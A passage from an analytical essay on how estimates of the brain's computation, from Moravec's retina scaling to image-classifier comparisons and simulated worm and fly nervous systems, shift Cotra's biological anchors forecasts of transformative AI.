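| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

The results span eight orders of magnitude, from 1e12 to 1e20, twice as many as Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates. Some of the spread comes from measurement error. For example, Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar's dimensions imply 0.4 grams. But scaling by neurons and scaling by synapses would give different results even if every measurement were perfect.

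Each ratio assumes that the chosen unit does the same amount of computing everywhere in the brain. The retina has about 1e8 neurons and 1e9 synapses, so Moravec's estimate of 1e9 calculations per second comes to ten per neuron or one per synapse. Neurons elsewhere in the brain have hundreds of times as many synapses on average, so they can't match the retina's rate both per neuron and per synapse. The forecaster has to decide whether neurons or synapses do the computing, which is the question the functional method was supposed to avoid.

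In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled his figure for the retina up to the whole brain by neuron count and got 1e13 operations per second. He later scaled the same figure by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 1e14.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, challenged Moravec's switch to volume. He argued that differences in tissue make volumes impossible to compare, and preferred neuron count, which he put at 1,000 to 10,000 times as high in the brain as in the retina. He concluded that Moravec's 1e14 might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio implies that it is too large, because multiplying the retina's 1e9 by 1,000 to 10,000 gives only 1e12 to 1e13. He also argued separately for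 a higher figure. If the cortex has 1e8 columns of about 100 neurons, each column is linked to 1% of the others, and each link carries 100 spikes per second, the cortex handles 1e16 spikes per second.

Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy. Brains should therefore get as much computation as possible from each unit of volume, and one neuron with 10,000 synapses might compute as much as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He also rejected counts like Sandberg's 1e16, because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation depending on how the parts are arranged.

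This reply gives a reason to think that the brain uses its volume well, but it does not show that tissues with different jobs perform the same amount of computation per cubic millimetre. Two well-designed chips can also differ in FLOP/s per transistor.

Sandberg also objected that the retina is not typical brain tissue, because it is highly specialised and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Experts whom Carlsmith consulted added that the retina probably changes less with experience and that its signals mostly flow in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing machine equivalent. But he pointed out that the error could go either way. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed more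 computing into it than into the average piece of brain. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Open Philanthropy that it is not particularly simple, since it probably has about a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

### The visual cortex and image classifiers

The cortex is more representative of the brain than the retina is, but scientists know less about what it does. Carlsmith compares the visual cortex with networks that classify photographs. One of these, EfficientNet-B2, sorts images into 1,000 categories and includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person does. It uses 1e9 FLOP per image, so it needs 1e10 FLOP/s to match the human speed of about ten images per second.

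To scale this up, Carlsmith also needs to estimate the share of the brain's processing that goes to this kind of classification and an allowance for whatever people do better than the network.

whole-brain FLOP/s = 1e10 × allowance ÷ share of the brain

| Case | Allowance | Part of the brain doing the task | Share of the whole brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 1e13 to 1e14 |
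| Middle | 100 | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 1,000 | 1% of the primary visual cortex | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The allowance of 10 accounts for the difference in input size, since the network receives about 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The allowance of 100 is the extra compute used by a 2020 network that coped better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith admits that 1,000 is a guess. He calculates the shares from neuron counts, so this method depends on a physical unit too.

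There is some evidence that image classifiers and the visual cortex do similar things. Santiago Cadena and colleagues found in 2019 that a network trained only to classify images could explain 51.6% of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. A network trained directly on the neurons' activity explained slightly less, 49.8%. Other researchers have used such networks to design images that make neurons in a later visual area fire faster than natural images do. "Digital twin" networks now predict activity across parts of the mouse cortex.

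However, explainable variation is only part of the total. Of the 307 neurons that Cadena's group recorded, only about half had more than 15% of their variation explained by the image, and the average among those was about 28%. The classifier therefore accounts for roughly

1/2 × 28% × 1/2 = 7%

of the variation in the area's activity. Much of the rest may be noise, or may concern other things. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it believes it is in a maze. The visual cortex also fills in missing stages of a movement and learns from experience, and a simple classifier does neither.

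It isn't clear that 7% of variation means 7% of processing either. Carlsmith doubts that the share of processing is well defined, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow does some of a horse's work, but dividing the wheelbarrow's cost by that fraction would be a strange way to estimate the horse's strength.

The choice of task also affects the estimate. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in one picture, uses 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. If Carlsmith had used it with the same shares and allowances, every figure in the table would be 300 times higher. Yet people seem to use the same brain areas to locate objects in a picture and to name them. A network that does more should need a smaller allowance and match a larger share of the cortex, but nobody knows how much of the factor of 300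 this would cancel.

Carlsmith takes these estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't far too low, because an estimate well above 1e17 requires fairly extreme assumptions about the share and the allowance.

### Drexler's comparison with 1e15 FLOP/s

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, uses the same method on several tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to argue that 1e15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity. A machine with that much compute cost about $150,000 in 2017. For each task, he compares the fraction of the machine's capacity that the task needs with the fraction of the brain's activity that people would need for an equivalent task. If the brain's fraction is larger, the machine has more capacity than the brain.

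| Task | FLOP/s at human speed | Fraction of a 1e15 FLOP/s machine | Drexler's fraction of the brain | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 1e10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1e13 |
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 1e11 | 0.01% | 1% | 1e13 |

Drexler concedes that the fractions for the brain are uncertain, because no part of the brain does exactly what these machines do. He argues that they don't need to be accurate, because the brain would exceed 1e15 FLOP/s only if people used less than a hundred-thousandth of their brain activity to classify images and less than a millionth to transcribe speech. He thinks a fraction below a thousandth is hard to defend for extracting the image features that networks and early vision have in common.

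Carlsmith's middle estimate for image classification is 100 to 1,000 times higher than Drexler's, although both start from 1e10 FLOP/s. A factor of 100 comes from Carlsmith's allowance for the network's shortcomings. Drexler leaves this out because he asks only how much brain activity it would take to do what the machine does. The rest of the difference arises because Carlsmith assumes the task uses a smaller share of the brain. Drexler doesn't need to define human-level vision, but his answer is harder to check because no brain does only what the machine does.

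Drexler treats the agreement between tasks as support for his conclusion, and adds that Moravec's retina estimate also implies a brain of about 1e14 FLOP/s. But he could only use tasks that machines already performed well in 2019, which probably biases his examples toward tasks that need relatively little compute. If some other part of human thinking needed 1e18 FLOP/s, no machine of the time would have been doing it, so it couldn't have appeared in his table. Moravec's estimate has the same problem, since he chose the retina partly because robots could already do some of its work.

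The bias would matter less if brain tissue did about the same amount of computing per unit of activity whatever the task. Drexler's method assumes this when it scales up from a fraction. The assumption is more plausible within the cortex, whose structure is fairly uniform, than between the cortex and the retina. Language models now perform so many tasks that forecasters can compare them with the whole brain, which reduces the bias and removes the need to guess a fraction.

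Drexler's estimate also excludes the formation of long-term memories, so 1e15 FLOP/s is his figure for using skills, not for acquiring them. He calculates separately that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s could train the image and speech systems in hours, at about 1e19 FLOP each, and the translation system in about 12 days, at 1e21 FLOP. Children take years to learn to see and speak, but they learn from far fewer examples, so these shorter training times don't show that the machines' way of learning would be enough for everything a person learns.

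## How the choice of unit moves a forecast

The estimates so far run from about 1e12 FLOP/s to well over 1e21, and Cotra's forecast has to start from one of them. A higher estimate moves the forecast date later, by an amount that depends on how many times the estimate is used in the calculation and how fast developers' compute is growing.

### From brain compute to training compute

Cotra begins with a probability distribution for the run-time compute of a transformative model, centred on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central value for the brain. To convert this into a number of parameters, she assumes that a network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and that the model would run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. She bases the second range partly on the rate at which synapses receive spikes and partly on human behaviour. People speak about 2.5 words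 per second, read about four, and take between a tenth and a quarter of a second to react.

Together, these ranges allow anything from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s could have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra expects researchers to aim for the smaller models, which need less data, and settles on a ratio of about 30. That gives 3e14 parameters. The number of data points is then

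1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 = 6.5e14

or about two per parameter. Because of the exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters needs only 6.3 times as much data.

Each data point lasts for one effective horizon, and Cotra thinks anything from a second to several years is plausible. The case for a horizon of years is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, so it may take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. The case for seconds or minutes is that people can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, and that skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

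A real training run would mix tasks of many lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction of the data goes to tasks of one second, the same fraction of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

Cotra therefore splits the range into three anchors with median horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. For the first of these, the central values give

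1e16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 6.5e14 data points = 2e32 FLOP

and the other two give 2e35 and 2e38. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying central values, and her medians are lower, at 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with 7.5e8 parameters and an average horizon of about five years. The lifetime and evolution anchors skip the formula. The lifetime anchor starts from a billion seconds of brain activity:

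1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This is only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra raises the median to 1e27 FLOP, mainly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and the language model GPT-3 read for the equivalent of about 100. She then rules out everything below 1e23 FLOP and gives less weight to values between 1e23 and 1e27, because some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if a run the size of AlphaStar's were enough. That removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raises its median to 1e28.

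For the evolution anchor, she multiplies about 1e16 seconds of evolution by 1e21 animals alive at any one time and 1e4 FLOP/s per animal, which gives 1e41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Typical horizon | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not used | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 5 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
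| Long-horizon neural network | 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Not used | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of the six is enough | | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

Cotra sets the weights by judgment. She treats the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it, or something requiring less compute, would work with 2020 methods. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expects human feedback and similar techniques to shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude. She doubts the genome anchor because it implies that researchers could have spent a few million dollars to train a model the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games, and nobody had done so.

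### How each anchor responds to the unit

The lifetime anchor moves in proportion to the brain estimate. If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, a lifetime of thinking takes 1e26 FLOP instead of 1e24. If the brain performs only 1e13 FLOP/s, the anchor's median before the correction for existing AI systems would be 1e25 FLOP, in the middle of the range that Cotra discounts. Someone who thinks the brain does very little computation should therefore also give this anchor less weight, because developers could already have afforded the training run it describes.

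The genome anchor also moves in proportion, since its number of parameters is fixed.

The neural network anchors shift more, because a larger model also needs more data. A tenfold increase in run-time compute requires 6.3 times as much data, so training compute rises 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, which translates to a range of 7.2 orders of magnitude in training compute.

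| Anchor | Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e15 | 1e17 | 1e21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before the correction | 1e25 | 1e27 | 1e29 | 1e33 |
| Short horizon | 3e27 | 1e31 | 4e34 | 6e41 |
| Genome | 3e31 | 3e33 | 3e35 | 3e39 |
| Medium horizon | 8e30 | 3e34 | 1e38 | 2e45 |
| Long horizon | 3e34 | 1e38 | 4e41 | 6e48 |
| Evolution, if all animals change equally | 1e39 | 1e41 | 1e43 | 1e47 |

The figure of 1.8 could be somewhat too low. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) called DeepMind's Chinchilla paper a major update against the neural network timelines. That paper found that a language model's training data should grow in direct proportion to its parameters, with about 20 words or word fragments per parameter. If the same rule held for a transformative model, each additional order of magnitude of run-time compute would add two orders of magnitude to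 the training compute, rather than 1.8. A model with 3e14 parameters would then need about nine times as much data as Cotra's formula gives it.

A more serious problem is that the model's parameters may not need to increase at all. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has reviewed Cotra's report, breaks the central estimate down in *Biological Anchors* into 1e15 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike. A forecaster could reach 1e17 FLOP per second by assuming 100 times as many synapses, and a comparable network would then plausibly need 100 times as many parameters. But the forecaster could instead assume that each spike takes 100 FLOP to model. The number of connections would then stay the same, and there may be no more to learn. Cotra's method gives the same result in both cases, because it always derives the parameters from the run-time compute at the same ratio. In the second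 case, training compute should arguably rise by two orders of magnitude instead of 3.6.

The choice of unit matters most for the highest estimates. A brain figure of about 1e21 FLOP/s comes from running a deep network in place of every neuron. Under Cotra's ratio, a model using that much compute would have 3e20 parameters, at least 300,000 times the number of synapses in the brain. But most of the computation in those deep networks reproduces the fixed physics of a dendrite, which a developer wouldn't have to train again for each neuron. If the higher brain figure raised only the run-time compute and not the parameter count, the medium-horizon anchor would be 3e40 FLOP, about 60,000 times less than the 2e45 in the table. A forecaster who thinks, as Kording suggested, that learning also tunes the channels in a neuron's membrane has a better reason to raise both the run-time compute and the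 parameter count.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor depends on the compute of a worm, which can change with the choice of unit even when the human figure doesn't. She based the worm's figure on its synapses. Suppose a forecaster instead counts neurons and simulates each one with Izhikevich's model in one-millisecond steps, which takes 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. A human brain's 1e11 neurons would need 1.3e15 FLOP/s, close to Cotra's central value, so the other five anchors would barely move. But the best-studied nematode's 302 neurons would need 4e6 FLOP/s, about 400 times what Cotra assumed, and the evolution anchor would rise to 4e43 FLOP. The worm's figure changes more because the worm has only about 25 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has thousands.

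The compute estimate for a human brain can also rise without the worm's rising, if human neurons need more compute because of their large dendrites. Cotra's evolution anchor would then stay about where it is, because its average ancestor is so small.

The estimate can also start from energy. Ege Erdil, a researcher in AI forecasting, converted the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into computation at Landauer's limit and got 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, replaced this limit with more realistic rates. The human brain's ratio of computation to energy gives 6e40 FLOP, and the whole body's gives 2e40. They regard both as upper bounds because the average living thing presumably processes information less efficiently than a human brain or body.

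This revision still depends on the unit, because calculating the brain's FLOP per joule requires first deciding how many FLOP it performs. The result also depends heavily on how much of the sunlight to include. At 1e15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, 6e40 FLOP would take about 1e27 joules. Earth receives about 1.7e17 joules of sunlight per second, or 1.7e33 over the 1e16 seconds in Cotra's calculation, so 6e40 FLOP corresponds to less than a millionth of the total. A different estimate of the share that passed through nervous systems could easily change the result by more than the two- to fivefold reduction from 1e41.

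Ahuja and Schmidt also collected other people's criticisms of the anchor. Nuño Sempere pointed out that evolution needed an environment as well as brains, but he estimated that simulating one would take 5e27 to 4e29 FLOP or more, which is negligible beside 1e41. A blogger estimated 1e60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Erdil argued that the requirement could be up to six orders of magnitude higher, because intelligence may have failed to evolve on most planets and people can only find themselves on one where it did. These criticisms could move the anchor much further than Ahuja and Schmidt's own revision. However, raising it by even six orders of magnitude would have a limited effect on the median date, because the anchor carries 10% of the weight and already lies far above the middle of the distribution.

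### From orders of magnitude to years

To turn these differences into years, we need to know how fast effective compute grows. If it multiplies by the same factor every year, then

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares predicted and actual growth in the effective compute of the largest training runs. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected it to grow 3.6-fold per year, but later data from Epoch AI put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Epoch's figure for physical compute alone also happens to be 3.6-fold, and better algorithms supply the remaining factor of about three. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under a year at the faster one.

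The next table starts from 1e23 FLOP in 2020, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and assumes a constant growth rate. The first year in each cell is for 3.6-fold growth and the second for 10.7-fold.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 2024 / 2022 | 2028 / 2024 | 2034 / 2028 | 2040 / 2031 |
| 1e15 | 2027 / 2024 | 2034 / 2028 | 2041 / 2031 | 2047 / 2035 |
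| 1e17 | 2031 / 2026 | 2041 / 2031 | 2047 / 2035 | 2053 / 2038 |
| 1e21 | 2038 / 2030 | 2054 / 2038 | 2060 / 2042 | 2066 / 2045 |

Moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's range (1e13 FLOP/s) to the top (1e17 FLOP/s) delays a neural network anchor's forecast by about 13 years at the slower rate and seven at the faster one. The lifetime anchor's forecast moves by about seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster one, and a neural network anchor's would move by the same amount if the extra FLOP didn't bring extra parameters. Each order of magnitude in the brain estimate adds an average of about 1.6 orders of magnitude to the training compute across all six anchors, using Cotra's weights. On that average, moving across Carlsmith's range delays the forecast by about 11 years at the slower rate and six at the faster one.

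Some of the faster-growth dates have already passed. With 10.7-fold growth, the lifetime anchor gives a date of 2026 or earlier for every brain estimate up to 1e17, and the short-horizon anchor with a brain estimate of 1e13 gives 2024. No AI model has made the world economy grow ten times faster, so these combinations now look less likely. But the dates are medians of very wide distributions. Cotra's distribution for the lifetime anchor has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so the passing of its median date by a year or two is weak evidence against it.

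The medium-horizon anchor reaches 2041 in the table with the brain at 1e15. Epoch AI reports that Cotra's full model gives a median of 2052 for transformative AI, which Cotra rounds to 2050, with an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The full model's median is later mainly because Cotra didn't assume steady growth. She expected spending to increase rapidly up to 2025, then double every two years until one training run cost 1% of the largest national economy, and then grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% per year. She also capped the gains from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

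Once spending levels off, the choice of unit matters much more. Suppose the price of compute still halves every 2.5 years and better algorithms halve the requirement every two. Effective compute then grows

1.03 × 1.32 × 1.41 = 1.9-fold per year

and one order of magnitude takes 3.5 years. If algorithms stop improving as well, growth falls to 1.36-fold and an order of magnitude takes 7.5 years.

Growth could level off early because it has been so fast. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold per year until 2030 and 1.9-fold per year after that. With the brain at 1e13 FLOP/s, developers still reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2028, before the slowdown. At 1e15 they reach it in 2034, at 1e17 in 2047, and at 1e21 in about 2072. The slowdown widens the gap between the 1e13 and 1e17 dates from seven years to 19. How much the brain computes therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects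 investment in AI to run out soon than to one who expects it to continue.

### Horizon length, prices and spending

Uncertainty about the horizon is about as large as uncertainty about the brain. Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith's range for the brain produces a spread of 7.2. But the range for the brain may be easier to narrow. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the training compute of a transformative model. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers can save compute in ways the formula ignores, for example by giving a model easy tasks before hard ones.

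Alexander argues that the horizon made little difference. He thinks the most plausible value is hours to days, and using only that anchor barely changes Cotra's result because it lies near the middle of her distribution. He also rules out horizons of seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. This doesn't quite follow, because the horizon in Cotra's formula is the delay before useful feedback in training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. A model could learn to do day-long projects from feedback that mostly arrives within minutes, which is the assumption behind the short-horizon anchor.

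Forecasts of prices and spending have moved the result further than any plausible change in the brain estimate. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. About 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, answered each relevant question. Cotra's training requirements, and therefore her figure for the brain, stayed the same.

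| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |

With these inputs, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The most aggressive set of superforecaster inputs gave about 2065, and the most conservative gave a date after 2100. Hadshar found that slower growth in spending made the biggest difference. Slower growth also makes the choice of unit more important. The superforecasters' three rates imply that effective compute doubles every year, so it would take about 24 years to grow by the 7.2 orders of magnitude between a brain of 1e13 and one of 1e17.

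The superforecasters' spending forecasts were probably much too low. They made them in 2022, and by 2023 Epoch estimated that the largest training run had already cost more than they expected for 2024. The superforecasters also didn't endorse the model's date. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%.

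### Why Cotra's median was late

Alexander (2026) considers 2050 much too late, and most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He attributes the error mainly to underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 1.3 each year, but the actual figure was about three. This difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, between the forecast 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute and the actual 10.7-fold growth. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither forecaster had included.

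Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold per year. Cotra assumed slower progress, 1.3-fold per year, because a transformative model would have to be good at many things, and researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. That adjustment accounted for about a third of the error, and the difference between AlexNet and frontier AI accounted for the rest. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains.

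The growth rate matters so much because the medium-horizon anchor was about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 2020 starting point of 1e23 FLOP. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed for each of those orders of magnitude, whereas an error in the brain estimate adds or removes a fixed number of them. Correcting growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold moves the anchor from 2041 to 2031. To get the same change, Cotra would have had to lower the brain estimate by nearly three orders of magnitude, to about 1e12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

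Davidson's model adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into the same model, and it gave 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's method was sound apart from one or two inputs, since 2030 is close to what many people in the field now expect. But a forecast can match current expectations and still be wrong. If the brain estimate is two orders of magnitude too low and another input is too pessimistic, the errors could cancel and still give 2030.

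Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had made a related criticism of Cotra's model. The model used a probability distribution for the training requirement but single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. This made the model overconfident and drew attention to uncertainty about the brain and away from the input that turned out to matter most.

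More recent evidence suggests even faster growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency about sixfold per year. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold per year, effective compute would grow about 22-fold, and the gap between brain estimates of 1e13 and 1e17 would shrink to a little over five years. This calculation is rough because the two growth rates come from different studies.

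Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's record of its own models to calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the relation between loss and effective compute hasn't changed, developers are now gaining orders of magnitude of effective compute about seven times as fast. At that speed, choosing a brain estimate of 1e17 instead of 1e13 would move a forecast by about a year. However, the record covers one company and measures predictions of that company's own code, and less than a year of rapid improvement doesn't show that the pace will last. If progress slows, each remaining order of magnitude will take longer, and the brain estimate determines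 how many remain.

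## Evidence from simulated nervous systems

The most direct way to find out how much detail a brain model needs would be to simulate an animal's nervous system in as much detail as possible and check that the simulated animal behaves like the real one. Researchers would then remove one kind of detail at a time until the behaviour broke down. The compute used by the simplest version that still worked would be enough to reproduce that animal's behaviour.

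Nobody has run this test on a whole animal, because no simulation behaves enough like one to start from. Most researchers have instead started with a simple model and tested how much it gets right. If a model with one voltage per neuron and one number per synapse behaves like a fly in situations it was not fitted to, that is strong evidence that those behaviours don't require finer detail.

A failure is much harder to interpret. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the problem into scanning (reading out a particular brain's connections and their strengths) and "functionalization" (learning the rules by which neurons compute). A simple model might fail because its rules are too simple, in which case the brain may need more compute. But it might also fail because the synapse measurements were poor, and better measurements would fix that without more FLOP/s.

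Removing detail fairly also requires refitting the model after each removal. If a modeller deletes one type of ion channel and changes nothing else, the model may fail only because its other parameters were set to compensate for that channel.

### Circuits of a few cells

Researchers have come closest to this test in very small circuits, such as the one that produces the crab's stomach rhythms. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of such a circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

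A model can therefore match the rhythm with the wrong settings. Two models that produce the same rhythm might respond differently to warmer water or a neuromodulator, so a good test has to include conditions the modeller didn't use for fitting.

The locust's collision detector is a single large neuron, and scientists can write down much of what it does. As an object approaches, the neuron's firing rate follows the speed at which the image expands, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the image grows. Written with the logarithms that the cell appears to use, this is:

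firing rate ∝ exp(log(speed) − constant × size)

If a logarithm or an exponential takes ten FLOP, the whole formula takes about 22. Evaluating it every millisecond would take about 22,000 FLOP/s. Simulating the same cell as 500 dendritic segments, at the Hodgkin–Huxley model's 1.2e6 FLOP/s each, would take 6e8 FLOP/s, about 27,000 times as much.

However, the formula was incomplete. In 2018, Richard Dewell and Fabrizio Gabbiani found that the neuron also responds differently to a solid approaching object than to the same changes in light scattered across the visual field, and that this difference depends on channels in its dendrites. Anyone who had replaced the neuron with the formula before then would have lost this ability without knowing it existed.

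### The worm

The nematode *C. elegans* seems the ideal whole animal for the test because it has only 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from nerve to muscle and 600 gap junctions. An ordinary computer can simulate a network of this size. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, found no model that reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes searching for food, sleeping, and learning to avoid harmful smells.

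OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals pass both ways. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. Its developers set the synapse strengths so that the network's activity would match recordings.

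Removing the neurons' fibres, the synapses or the gap junctions changed the network's activity and made the worm move forward less well. These removals were too drastic to show which unit to count. To find out whether the compartments matter, someone would have to fit a network of single-compartment neurons to the same recordings and see if it steers equally well.

The lack of a full model of the worm's nervous system after four decades may mean that wiring and simple neurons aren't enough to build one, and there is some direct evidence for this. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light, measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells, and found that the signals often didn't follow the wiring. The main reason was chemical signalling outside synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no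 simulation that included them.

Adding neuropeptides would not take much compute, though. A program that tracked 300 of them at each of 302 neurons, with ten updates per second and ten FLOP per update, would need about 9e6 FLOP/s. Updating all 5,600 synapses and gap junctions every millisecond, at one FLOP each, takes 5.6e6 FLOP/s. So the neuropeptides might raise the total two- or threefold, much less than the factors that separate the main units.

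A simulation of the worm can't easily avoid updating every synapse each millisecond, because most of the worm's neurons don't seem to spike. Their voltages rise and fall smoothly, and their synapses release neurotransmitter in proportion to voltage, so there are no separate synaptic events to trigger updates instead. Simulating the worm's synapses would therefore take several hundred times Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s, as would simulating its neurons.

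Missing measurements are probably the bigger obstacle. In one of the better datasets, researchers recorded about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 worms for 16 minutes, at fewer than two images per second. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few cells, and modellers fill in the rest from other cells or other species. Models that leave out the biology, and so require no choice of biological unit, are also short of data. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead, and the best-scaling design's error fell by a factor of 1.57 each time the amount of data doubled. The team estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

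Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Behaviours that all worms share therefore can't depend on every one of those connections, just as the stomach rhythm doesn't depend on one set of synaptic strengths.

### The fly

Simple models have had their clearest success in the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from a map of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with electrical properties taken from earlier studies. The researchers used predictions of each cell's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other cells.

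The fly simulation has only one fitted number, the size of the voltage change from a single synapse. It was set so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons makes a particular motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. This neuron lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

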